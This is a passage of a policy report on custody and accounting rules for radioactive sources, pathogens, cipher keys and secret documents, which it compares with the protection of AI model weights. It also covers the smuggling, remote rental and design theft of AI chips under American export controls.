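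The true share of thefts that happen in transport could be higher or lower than the reported 55%, because states may miss some kinds of theft more often than others. Suppose states report every transport theft but only half of the thefts from buildings. The database would show the present 400 transport thefts and 330 others, but the true numbers would be 400 and 660, and the share in transport would be 38%. If states were instead more likely to miss transport thefts, the true share would be above 55%. The IAEA's conclusion that transport needs better protection is still reasonable, because 400 thefts are serious whatever the percentage.

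Thefts are also rare compared with the number of shipments. The 400 thefts reported over 33 years average about 12 a year, and Nuclear News cites an IAEA estimate of 20 million shipments annually. The reported rate is therefore less than one theft per million shipments. Even if states reported only one theft in ten, the true rate would be about six per million.

### Goiânia: an abandoned source

The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, which killed four people, began when a private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises at the end of 1985 and left a caesium-137 treatment machine in the old building. The clinic's licence required it to tell the regulator, but it did not. Workers later demolished part of the building, and anyone could walk in.

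On 13 September 1987 two men removed the source from the machine, hoping to sell it as scrap, and broke the capsule open. A scrap dealer bought the pieces and noticed that the powder inside glowed blue in the dark. He showed it to friends and relatives, some of whom took grains home. Several people fell ill, but their doctors did not suspect radiation. On 28 September the dealer's wife took the remains to a health office by bus. A physicist identified the danger the next day with a borrowed detector, 16 days after the theft and nearly two years after the clinic had left.

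The source had an activity of 50.9 TBq, 509 times the danger value *D* for caesium-137. Today it would be in Category 2 and listed in the American registry. A yearly reconciliation might have exposed the problem before the theft, because the clinic would have had to confirm that it still held a machine it had left in a ruin, though a careless holder could have confirmed this without looking. But no reporting system could have helped while only the clinic knew about the source and did not report it.

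### Tepojaco: a stolen truck

On 2 December 2013, thieves at Tepojaco, near Mexico City, stole a truck that was carrying a Category 1 cobalt-60 source from a hospital in Tijuana to a waste storage site. They apparently wanted the truck and did not know what was in it. Because the driver was there when they took it, the authorities could learn of the theft without waiting for a stock count or a missed delivery. Mexico informed the IAEA and warned the public that the source could be extremely dangerous outside its shielding.

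Searchers found the source two days later in a field near Hueypoxtla. Someone had removed it from its shielding, but the capsule was intact and had not contaminated the area. Specialists used a robot to put it into a safe container, finishing on 10 December.

Quick reporting kept the search to two days, but that was still long enough for someone to remove the shielding. The position monitoring that American rules require for Category 1 shipments might have led the police to the truck sooner. But a tracker on the truck would not have shown where the source was once someone had carried it away.

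### Western Australia: a capsule lost on the road

In January 2023 a contractor took a density gauge from a Rio Tinto iron ore mine to Perth, about 1,400 kilometres away. The gauge contained a caesium-137 capsule 8 millimetres long and 6 millimetres wide. The package left the mine on 12 January and reached Perth on the 16th, but nobody opened it until the 25th. The gauge had come apart, a bolt was missing, and the capsule was gone. Officials suspected that vibration had shaken the gauge loose and that the capsule had dropped through the bolt hole onto the road.

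The package had arrived on time, so a delivery record would have shown nothing wrong. Only someone who opened the package or measured its radiation could tell that the capsule was missing. The capsule's activity was 0.019 TBq, or 0.19 times *D*, which puts it in Category 4. The American registry would not have listed it, although the reporting rule there would have required an immediate call.

The authorities at least knew the route. They warned the public on 27 January and drove along the highway with radiation detectors. On 1 February a search vehicle travelling at 70 kilometres an hour picked up a signal south of the mining town of Newman. The crew then used handheld detectors to find the capsule about two metres from the edge of the road, and officials confirmed from its serial number that it was the right one.

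### What recovery depends on

The search in Western Australia succeeded because the capsule gave off radiation. Health officials put the dose rate one metre away at about 2 millisieverts an hour. The rate from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so at *d* metres it is roughly

dose rate = 2 / *d*² millisieverts an hour.

At 10 metres this gives 0.02, around 200 times the natural background of about 0.0001. At 100 metres it gives 0.0002, only twice the background, and the air absorbs part of that. A detector in a passing car can therefore find such a capsule at the roadside but not on a farm a kilometre away, so searchers need to know roughly where to look. Shielding also hides a source. Five centimetres of lead weaken caesium's radiation by a factor of about 200, which would make it hard to distinguish from the background even at 10 metres. A strong source can also go unnoticed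 if nobody is measuring, as happened in Goiânia, where the radiation was strong enough to kill.

A search can also end only if there is one thing to find. Once the Australian officials had matched the serial number, they could call off the search and tell the public that the danger was over. In Goiânia there was no longer a single object to find, because people had carried the powder into houses, onto buses and into the street. The authorities checked some 112,000 people, found 249 contaminated, and produced about 3,500 cubic metres of waste in the cleanup. They accounted for an estimated 44 of the original 50.9 TBq. Spreading the powder created no new caesium, so they could at least measure the cleanup against a fixed total. There is no such total for a copied file of model weights, because anyone who has a copy can make another complete one.

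Finally, the source has to become harmless to others once it is back in custody. A capsule in a shielded container no longer exposes the public, and the thief keeps none of its radioactivity. Recovery is therefore worthwhile even after months or years. It cannot undo the doses people have already received, so the reporting deadlines for the strongest sources are set in hours.

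## How custody rules handle pathogens, cipher keys and secret documents

Governments also keep inventories of things that a thief can copy. A tiny sample of a pathogen can grow into a new stock, and anyone with a camera can copy a list of cipher keys or a secret report. Officials still count these items, but a count does not reveal copying, so they have had to add other measures.

### Pathogens: registered laboratories and counted vials

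American law puts several dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and the poison ricin, on a list of "select agents". A laboratory that works with them must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. The laboratory must name the agents, the rooms, the planned work and every person who will have access. Inspectors visit before the program issues the first certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew at least every three years.

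The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access, and approval lasts three years. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a criminal conviction.

Transfer rules are stricter for select agents than for radioactive sources, because a laboratory needs the programme's permission before it can transfer one.

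| Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Approved transfers | 231 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

Laboratories must report a theft, loss or release immediately. A release is an event that exposes a worker to the agent or lets it past the main containment barriers, such as a needlestick or a spill. Of the 273 releases, 190 came from organisations not on the register, such as hospital laboratories, which may handle a patient's specimen before they know what is in it. None of the releases made anyone ill.

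A loss means only that the laboratory cannot account for some material. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors. In some of these, staff had used or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory later found the material. The FBI receives every loss report, so it spends part of its time on clerical errors.

The figure of zero thefts is harder to interpret because it includes only thefts that a laboratory noticed and reported, and the theft of a living agent may leave no visible sign.

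### What a count of vials can miss

Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022), laboratories must keep a record of each sample in long-term storage, including whether they eventually used it up, transferred it or destroyed it. Samples in an ongoing experiment are "working stock" and need no such record. The guidance suggests about 30 days as the dividing line between the two.

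Toxins have no exemption for working stock, and staff must record how much remains in each vial after every use. The distinction makes sense because a toxin is a chemical and cannot reproduce, so if someone takes half of it, a careful measurement will show the loss. But someone who takes a trace of a bacterial culture can grow a new supply elsewhere while the original vial stays in its slot. Taking a vial out, starting new cultures from it and putting it back is not suspicious either, since the guidance gives this as an example of ordinary work.

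The programme relies on access rules for working stock. The material must stay in a secure, registered room, and only people with FBI clearance may handle it.

Laboratories may seal a box of rarely used samples with tamper-proof tape and check only the seal during their own audits, according to supplementary notes to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*. Inspectors can still have the box opened and every vial counted. The seal can reveal that someone has opened the box, which a count would miss if all the vials were still there.

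The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) concluded that relying heavily on counting vials of biological agents gives a false sense of security, because the agents replicate.

A panel advising the Pentagon was even less confident. After six weeks of briefings and visits to military laboratories, it concluded in the Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009) that an insider could probably get a biological agent out undetected whatever the countermeasures, and that a laboratory could only make this difficult and uncertain. The panel preferred better video monitoring to a rule that two people must always work together. It added that most adversaries would have easier sources than a military laboratory, such as nature or a less secure laboratory abroad. Its main advice was therefore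 to prepare for an attack by improving diagnosis, treatments and vaccines.

### The 2009 stock-taking at Fort Detrick

Counting vials also works only if the list of vials is complete. In January 2009, inspectors at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Fort Detrick, Maryland, opened a box that should have held 16 samples of an encephalitis virus and found 20. The Scientist's *Security woes halt Army research* quotes a memo in which the commander, Colonel John Skvorak, warned staff that there were very probably more unrecorded vials. He suspended most of the institute's research while staff searched for them, according to Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs*.

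Staff searched 335 freezers and refrigerators from 4 February to 27 May. They found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. This surplus equalled 13% of the about 70,000 items listed in the database. Researchers who had retired or moved on since 1943 had left most of it behind, and some samples dated from the Korean War. The vials were tiny, and ice could cover them. Some contained the agents of Ebola, plague and anthrax. The institute destroyed about half of the surplus and registered the samples that seemed useful.

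Officials stressed that nothing on the list was missing, but staff also found more than 9,200 vials that were not on it. If someone had taken an unregistered vial before 2009, staff would still have found everything on the list. The result therefore covers only the registered vials, and even for those it does not rule out that someone copied a sample.

The year before, staff had found three vials of the encephalitis virus missing. Army investigators concluded that someone had probably used them up without recording it. That is plausible, but a laboratory with poor records has little way to tell unrecorded use from theft. The Army added an annual check of everything in the database.

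### The anthrax letters

The spot check at Fort Detrick was part of the Army's response to the 2001 anthrax attacks. In September and October of that year, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. No laboratory had reported a theft that would have led the police to the sender, so investigators had to start from the spores.

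The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which many laboratories used for research, and the laboratories' stocks were almost identical genetically. But microbiologists noticed that a few colonies grown from the spores in the letters looked different from the rest, and the FBI's scientific partners developed tests for four of the mutations these colonies carried. The FBI collected more than 1,000 Ames samples from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Eight contained all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to a single flask at Fort Detrick, labelled RMR-1029.

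Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the institute, had charge of the flask. Other people also had access to it, and another laboratory held material from it, so genetics alone could not identify the sender. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as entry records that showed Ivins working alone at night shortly before the mailings. He killed himself in July 2008 after learning that prosecutors would charge him. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and no court tested the evidence.

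A National Academies review, requested by the FBI and published in 2011, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The investigators had not explored that possibility thoroughly enough.

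The reviewers also found that the flask could not have been the immediate source of the spores. If the spores did come from it, someone had grown a new batch from a sample. In that case, even a perfect inventory of containers might not have revealed the theft, because the thief needed only a small amount.

The mutations served as an unintended mark. Such a mark may reveal a copy's origin after the copy has surfaced, but its value depends on how likely another culture is to have the same mark by chance. A similar question arises for model fingerprints, which are traits that can show one AI model was derived from another.

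### Cipher keys: numbered copies with an expiry date

A cipher key is the secret setting used to turn a message into unreadable text and back. Since the nineteenth century, cipher designers have assumed that an enemy will eventually capture the cipher machine, so they try to make security depend on the key alone, which is small and easy to change.

For most of the Cold War, the American armed forces distributed cipher keys on paper, for instance as printed lists with a different setting for each day. Their accounting system resembled the one for radioactive sources, with a serial number on each copy of a sensitive list, a central record of which unit held it, a signed receipt for each handover and regular counts.

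Two further rules addressed copying. Two authorised people had to be present whenever anyone handled the most sensitive keys, so that nobody was alone with them. Each key was also valid for only a fixed period, often a single day, after which two people destroyed it and signed a record of its destruction.

The expiry date limits what a thief can gain. Someone who copies the key list for March can use it to read only that month's messages. An expired key can still decrypt messages that the enemy recorded while it was in use, so custodians have to destroy it promptly.

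### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967. For years he photographed key lists with a miniature camera and returned the originals to their safes, where they stayed until their destruction date, so the custodians' counts remained correct.

Walker had to keep stealing key lists because the keys kept changing. The ring operated for about 210 months, so continuous access to one cipher system with monthly lists would have required about 210 of them. When Walker left the Navy in 1976, he lost his access and had to depend on others. He had already recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, and later brought in his brother and son. Whitworth spent part of his career as a custodian of cipher material, responsible for the records meant to prevent theft.

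The accounting system never exposed them. Walker's former wife, Barbara, reported him to the FBI in November 1984, and agents arrested him in May 1985 after he left a package of secret documents for his Soviet contact. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected that summer, said the keys had let the Soviet Union read more than a million messages, a number that has not been independently confirmed.

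The Navy could not retrieve the photographs of the key lists, but it could protect new messages by changing the keys. The system had already been changing them every day, before anyone knew about the spies. That did not stop the spies because they kept supplying the new keys, so replacement worked only once they had lost their access. It could not protect messages that the Soviet Union had already recorded.

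Paper keys have since become less important. Modern systems can send encrypted keys between machines, so fewer people see a key they could photograph. The Navy also tightened two-person handling after the arrests. This safeguard can still fail, but a spy with a camera would have needed an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

### Secret documents: copy numbers and access logs

American companies that hold Top Secret documents must number each copy, record who receives it and normally check the whole stock once a year. Inspectors can use the numbers to identify a missing copy. If a leaked photocopy or photograph shows the number, investigators can also identify whose copy the leaker used. A careful leaker can cover the number or retype the text, so some organisations vary the wording of each copy slightly to let them trace a leaked passage to the copy's recipient.

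Copy numbers work poorly on a computer network, where hundreds of people may open the same file and each view creates a temporary copy. Officials rely instead on access logs, which record who opened, printed or downloaded a file and when.

A log is most useful when investigators already have the leaked document. In 2017 a news website showed American officials a secret report on Russian hacking to check whether it was genuine. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, found in its logs that six people had printed the report. One of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the website from her work computer, and she later pleaded guilty.

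### What Edward Snowden copied

Four years earlier, the NSA had much less information about a much larger leak. Edward Snowden worked for NSA contractors in Hawaii, for a time as a system administrator, and had broad access to the agency's network. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong with copies of a large collection of secret files, leaving the originals on the agency's servers. Newspapers began to publish some of the files in June.

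Officials never settled how many documents Edward Snowden had taken. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said in late 2013 that Snowden had given journalists up to 200,000. Other officials spoke of 1.7 million, and in 2016 the House intelligence committee said he had removed 1.5 million. Snowden and the journalists who worked with him disputed the higher figures.

Part of the difference comes from whether a count covers files opened, downloaded or passed on. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2014 that Snowden had probably been unable to download much of what he had looked at. Michael Flynn, who then led the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that his agency assumed Snowden had taken everything he touched. That assumption is prudent for limiting the damage, because underestimating what he took could expose an agent or an operation, but it is a poor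 estimate of how much he took.

Better logs would have narrowed the range, but the site in Hawaii reportedly lacked monitoring software that the NSA had already installed elsewhere. Administrators are also difficult to monitor because their job can involve moving large numbers of files, and some can alter the logs.

The NSA then announced that it would require a second person for certain administrator tasks and cut the number of administrators by about 90%. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the NSA had not fully carried out such measures. Two-person rules and smaller access lists are simple to describe, but they slow down work that an organisation depends on.

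### Remedies for things that can be copied

Officials kept the inventory in all three fields and added similar measures to it.

| Measure | Pathogens | Cipher keys | Secret documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting people | FBI records check, valid for three years | Security clearance | Security clearance |
| Limiting access | Named people in registered rooms | Two people for the most sensitive keys | Only those whose work requires it; a second person for some administrators' tasks |
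| Logging | Records of who entered the laboratory | Signed receipts and destruction records | Records of who opened, printed or downloaded a file |
| Marking copies | Usually none, though chance mutations may help | Serial number on the paper | Copy number or small changes in wording |
| Making the stolen copy useless | Not possible, though vaccines and treatments reduce the harm | Replace the key | Sometimes, by changing what the document describes |

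Vetting excludes some people who should not have access, but Walker, Whitworth and Snowden all held clearances, so it is weak protection unless each approved person's access is also limited. Logs and marks mostly help after a theft, when they can identify the thief or show how much was taken, though the fear of discovery may deter others. All four measures work even when the protected item can't be replaced, so governments can apply them to pathogens as readily as to keys, but none of them makes a stolen copy less useful to the thief.

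Whether a stolen copy can be made worthless depends on why it is valuable. A thief can use a stolen cipher key to read new messages only while its owner keeps using it, so the owner can protect those messages by changing keys, without recovering the copy. A stolen pathogen remains dangerous whatever the laboratory does with its own stock. For secret documents, the answer depends on what they reveal. A navy can change a radio frequency or a patrol route within days of a leak, but a design weakness in a submarine may take years to correct, and nobody can change a well-known informant's past.

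By this test, model weights resemble the pathogen. The developer can train a new model, but the thief can still run the stolen one unless it is encrypted and the thief lacks the key.

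## How AI chips, their computing power and their designs reach unauthorised users

Stealing an AI chip leaves a physical item missing, unlike copying a file of model weights. But a company that American law bars from buying advanced chips can get computing power without stealing chips. It can have them smuggled in, rent them where they are installed, or obtain a design and look for a factory to build it.

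### Export licences and end-user statements

An export licence is a government's permission to send a specific item to a specific recipient abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences for dual-use items. Whether a chip needs one depends mainly on its performance, its destination and its buyer.

BIS measures performance as total processing performance (TPP):

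TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the maximum number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 990 × 8, or 15,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

For users in China, BIS decides case by case whether to license chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed, and it presumes it will refuse stronger chips, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, falls below both limits. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), licensed shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the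 United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Nvidia has since told investors that it stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

A Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered (Crowell & Moring, 2026). It covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

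Sellers therefore have to know who their buyers are. They often ask for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. It usually includes a promise not to pass the goods on without permission. A seller who knows that the statement is false breaks the law by shipping. "Knowledge" in these rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore warning signs.

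A chip buyer makes its promise only once, which is a weaker duty than that of American holders of strong radioactive sources, who must confirm their stock every year. BIS can send an officer to inspect the chips later, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia.

### How smugglers divert chips

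Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could usually buy advanced chips without a licence if it did not belong to a Chinese group and was not buying for one. Smugglers therefore need a buyer that looks independent of Chinese groups. The buyer may be a reseller, a real data-centre operator or a shell company, which has legal papers but no real business. It orders complete servers, signs the end-user statement and takes delivery. A freight company then repacks the servers, describes them as ordinary computer parts and sends them on, sometimes through another country.

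The paperwork for the first sale can be genuine, and the manufacturer's records will correctly show that it shipped the servers to Malaysia, even when the statement about what happens to them afterwards is false. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about the final users. Press reports valued the transactions at about $390 million.

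### The Supermicro charges

American prosecutors alleged a much larger scheme in March 2026, when they charged three people connected with Supermicro, a California server maker. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and broker. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive. Prosecutors did not accuse Supermicro itself, according to Fortune (2026).

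Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers with Nvidia chips. Supermicro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its own premises in Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics firm put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

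Reports differ on what the best-known figure in the case, $2.5 billion, represents. Fox News gives it as the value of the diverted servers, while eWeek describes it as the amount the Southeast Asian company spent on servers under the arrangement in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors make a more specific claim about diversion, that about $510 million worth of servers bought between late April and mid-May 2025 went to China.

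Inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers while the real ones were in China. The Justice Department said surveillance video showed workers moving labels from the real servers to the dummies, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. If this is true, an inspector who compared the labels with a list would have found every number in place. To detect a dummy, the inspector would have to switch on the server and read each chip's identity from the chip itself.

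Within two weeks, the Justice Department announced a second case, accusing two Americans and a Hong Kong resident of conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

### A guilty plea and an open investigation

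Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Justice Department traced more than $50 million of the scheme's funding to China.

Prosecutors also charged two other men in the same investigation, alleging that members of the network bought chips through intermediaries who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The guilty pleas do not prove these allegations. If they are true, the chips were relabelled before they left the United States, so an inspection in Southeast Asia would have come too late.

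The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade US export controls. Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. In late 2026, Megaspeed still faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

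Even a visit to every Megaspeed site might not resolve the matter. Missing chips would be evidence of possible diversion, but Chinese customers may be using the chips over the internet even if all of them are present. Whether such remote use is lawful is a separate question.

### How many chips are smuggled

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, CNAS, 2025) gives the most widely cited estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024: between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist worked from press reports about individual smugglers and deals, and had to make assumptions about how much trade the reports had missed. The range is wide because nobody can observe the unreported trade directly.

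At $27,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, the median estimate of smuggled chips would be worth about $3.8 billion. That would equal about 3% of the roughly $115 billion in revenue Nvidia earned from data centres in its financial year 2025, which covers nearly the same period.

Other estimates of the scale of smuggling differ. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that two former American officials believed China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips. The Financial Times estimated the same month that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips into China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. It based this estimate on sales contracts, company filings and information from people involved in the trade.

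The Supermicro indictment alleges that one buyer diverted $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks of 2025. If each chip with its share of the server cost about $50,000, that is around 10,000 chips, as many as CNAS's lowest estimate for the whole of 2024. If the charges are proven, the lowest estimates are probably too low for 2025. Adding the $510 million to the Financial Times figure could count some servers twice, because the periods overlap.

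Nvidia has long described diversion as negligible or unproven. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and pointed out that a modern rack weighs nearly two tons. The company also argues that a data centre built from smuggled parts makes little economic sense because Nvidia won't service it.

The argument about weight is weaker now that Hao Global's owner has admitted exporting chips illegally, and freight companies move heavy racks every day. The lack of service probably raises a smuggler's costs, but a buyer with no lawful alternative may accept them. Nvidia's statement about the Thai case is also narrower than it sounds. Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, who sell the finished machines to others, so its checks on direct customers can work perfectly while a server still reaches an unauthorised user two sales later.

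### Hidden trackers and stolen cargo

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to gather evidence against smugglers. They chose shipments they considered likely to end up in China, and hid the trackers in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves.

A tracker can show that a server has gone to the wrong country even when every document lists a different destination. But smugglers know they can separate it from the goods. In a Californian case that year, an affidavit quoted one alleged participant telling another to look carefully for a tracker. A device in the packaging is useless once someone repacks the server, which smugglers do anyway to hide its origin. Trackers are therefore better suited to following a few shipments to expose a network than to continuously tracking thousands of chips.

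Ordinary cargo theft appears less often in the public record on AI chips. In one well-documented case, in October 2021, thieves stole a shipment of consumer graphics cards from a truck in California. The American manufacturer, EVGA, used serial numbers to refuse warranties on the stolen cards and let buyers check a number before paying. This may have lowered the cards' resale value, but it could not stop them from working.

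### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't import chips can rent them in a data centre abroad. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought 32 racks with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) for about $100 million. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai company that planned to use them for AI work. INF Tech said it followed American export rules and did no military research. The arrangement required no smuggling, and an inspector in Indonesia would have found all the racks at their declared location.

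BIS had already warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But the warning did not ban renting in general.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies that already need a licence to buy the chips. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

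The threshold is 12 million TPP, summed over the chips to which a data centre gives such companies access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

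If Indosat's 32 racks are GB200s, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. Renting 758 H100 chips at early 2026 prices would cost about $19 million a year. The limit therefore allows a small company's experiments, but not the training of one of the largest models in a single place.

Data centres count together if a network lets them share work and data "as a unified whole", so operators can't avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster between two connected buildings. But the limit seems to apply to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but quite practical for running many copies of a finished model.

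Under the rule, exporters are expected to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the exporter must presume that the use is forbidden unless it can resolve the doubt. Exporters must also keep records of these checks and tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

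The duty continues after delivery, so an operator that buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have not left the country, as National Law Review points out.

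The rule also addresses physical smuggling by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. These reports are a small step towards a registry, but they cover only the supplier's side of each sale, which is half of what the registry of radioactive sources receives.

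### The dispute over the rule's legal basis

Congress gave BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip remotely receives none of these. For this reason, BIS itself had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore considers it uncertain whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

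BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. Its case is strongest when a chip is sold, because the chip crosses a border and BIS has long required licences for goods based on what the recipient will do with them. The case is weaker when an operator already has the chips and only takes on a new customer. BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations define to include a change in an item's use within a foreign country. A court could accept that definition and still ask whether Congress meant it to cover the sale of a service.

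The sharpest disagreement is over whether BIS's 2023 rule already covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS now says it did, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice that its rules did not cover cloud services have good reason to object.

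In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale read this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule. Courts may not rule on its legality soon, because export control law exempts BIS from much of the ordinary court review of agency decisions. A data centre facing a penalty may have to challenge the rule in its defence.

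Enforcement will be difficult even if the rule is lawful. The operator can count its chips, but it also needs to know who controls each customer. A Singapore company with a Singapore bank account may be renting on behalf of someone in Shanghai. The sham companies in GAO's tests posed the same problem, but renting computing power involves no shipment that could be stopped.

### Copying a design

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal online account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU-based systems, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

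Ding pasted the contents of internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes into new files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid Google's monitoring. Meanwhile, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and he later founded another. In December 2023, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing, searched the records of his network activity and discovered the extent of the copying.

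Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well, since thousands of employees could open them. The jury rejected this defence, but design documents are harder to restrict than finished chips. A company can keep a chip in a few buildings, whereas engineers need the documents to do their work. Ding, like Edward Snowden, copied files and left the originals in place, so the logs were the only record of what he had taken.

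### From a stolen design to a chip

Someone who steals a chip design still needs a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture it. The foundry makes a set of patterned masks from the design and uses them to build up the circuits layer by layer, which takes months and requires machines that only a few companies can make. Other specialised firms then join the silicon to fast memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would recognise Google's or Nvidia's designs and has strong reason to refuse to make them for a thief.

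Moving a stolen design to another foundry would require redoing much of the layout, because engineers fit it to one foundry's process, with its own minimum distances and electrical properties. A Chinese foundry with older equipment would probably produce a larger, slower or less efficient chip. The stolen documents can still save years of trial and error, and the software and networking methods that Ding took might help someone who uses different chips.

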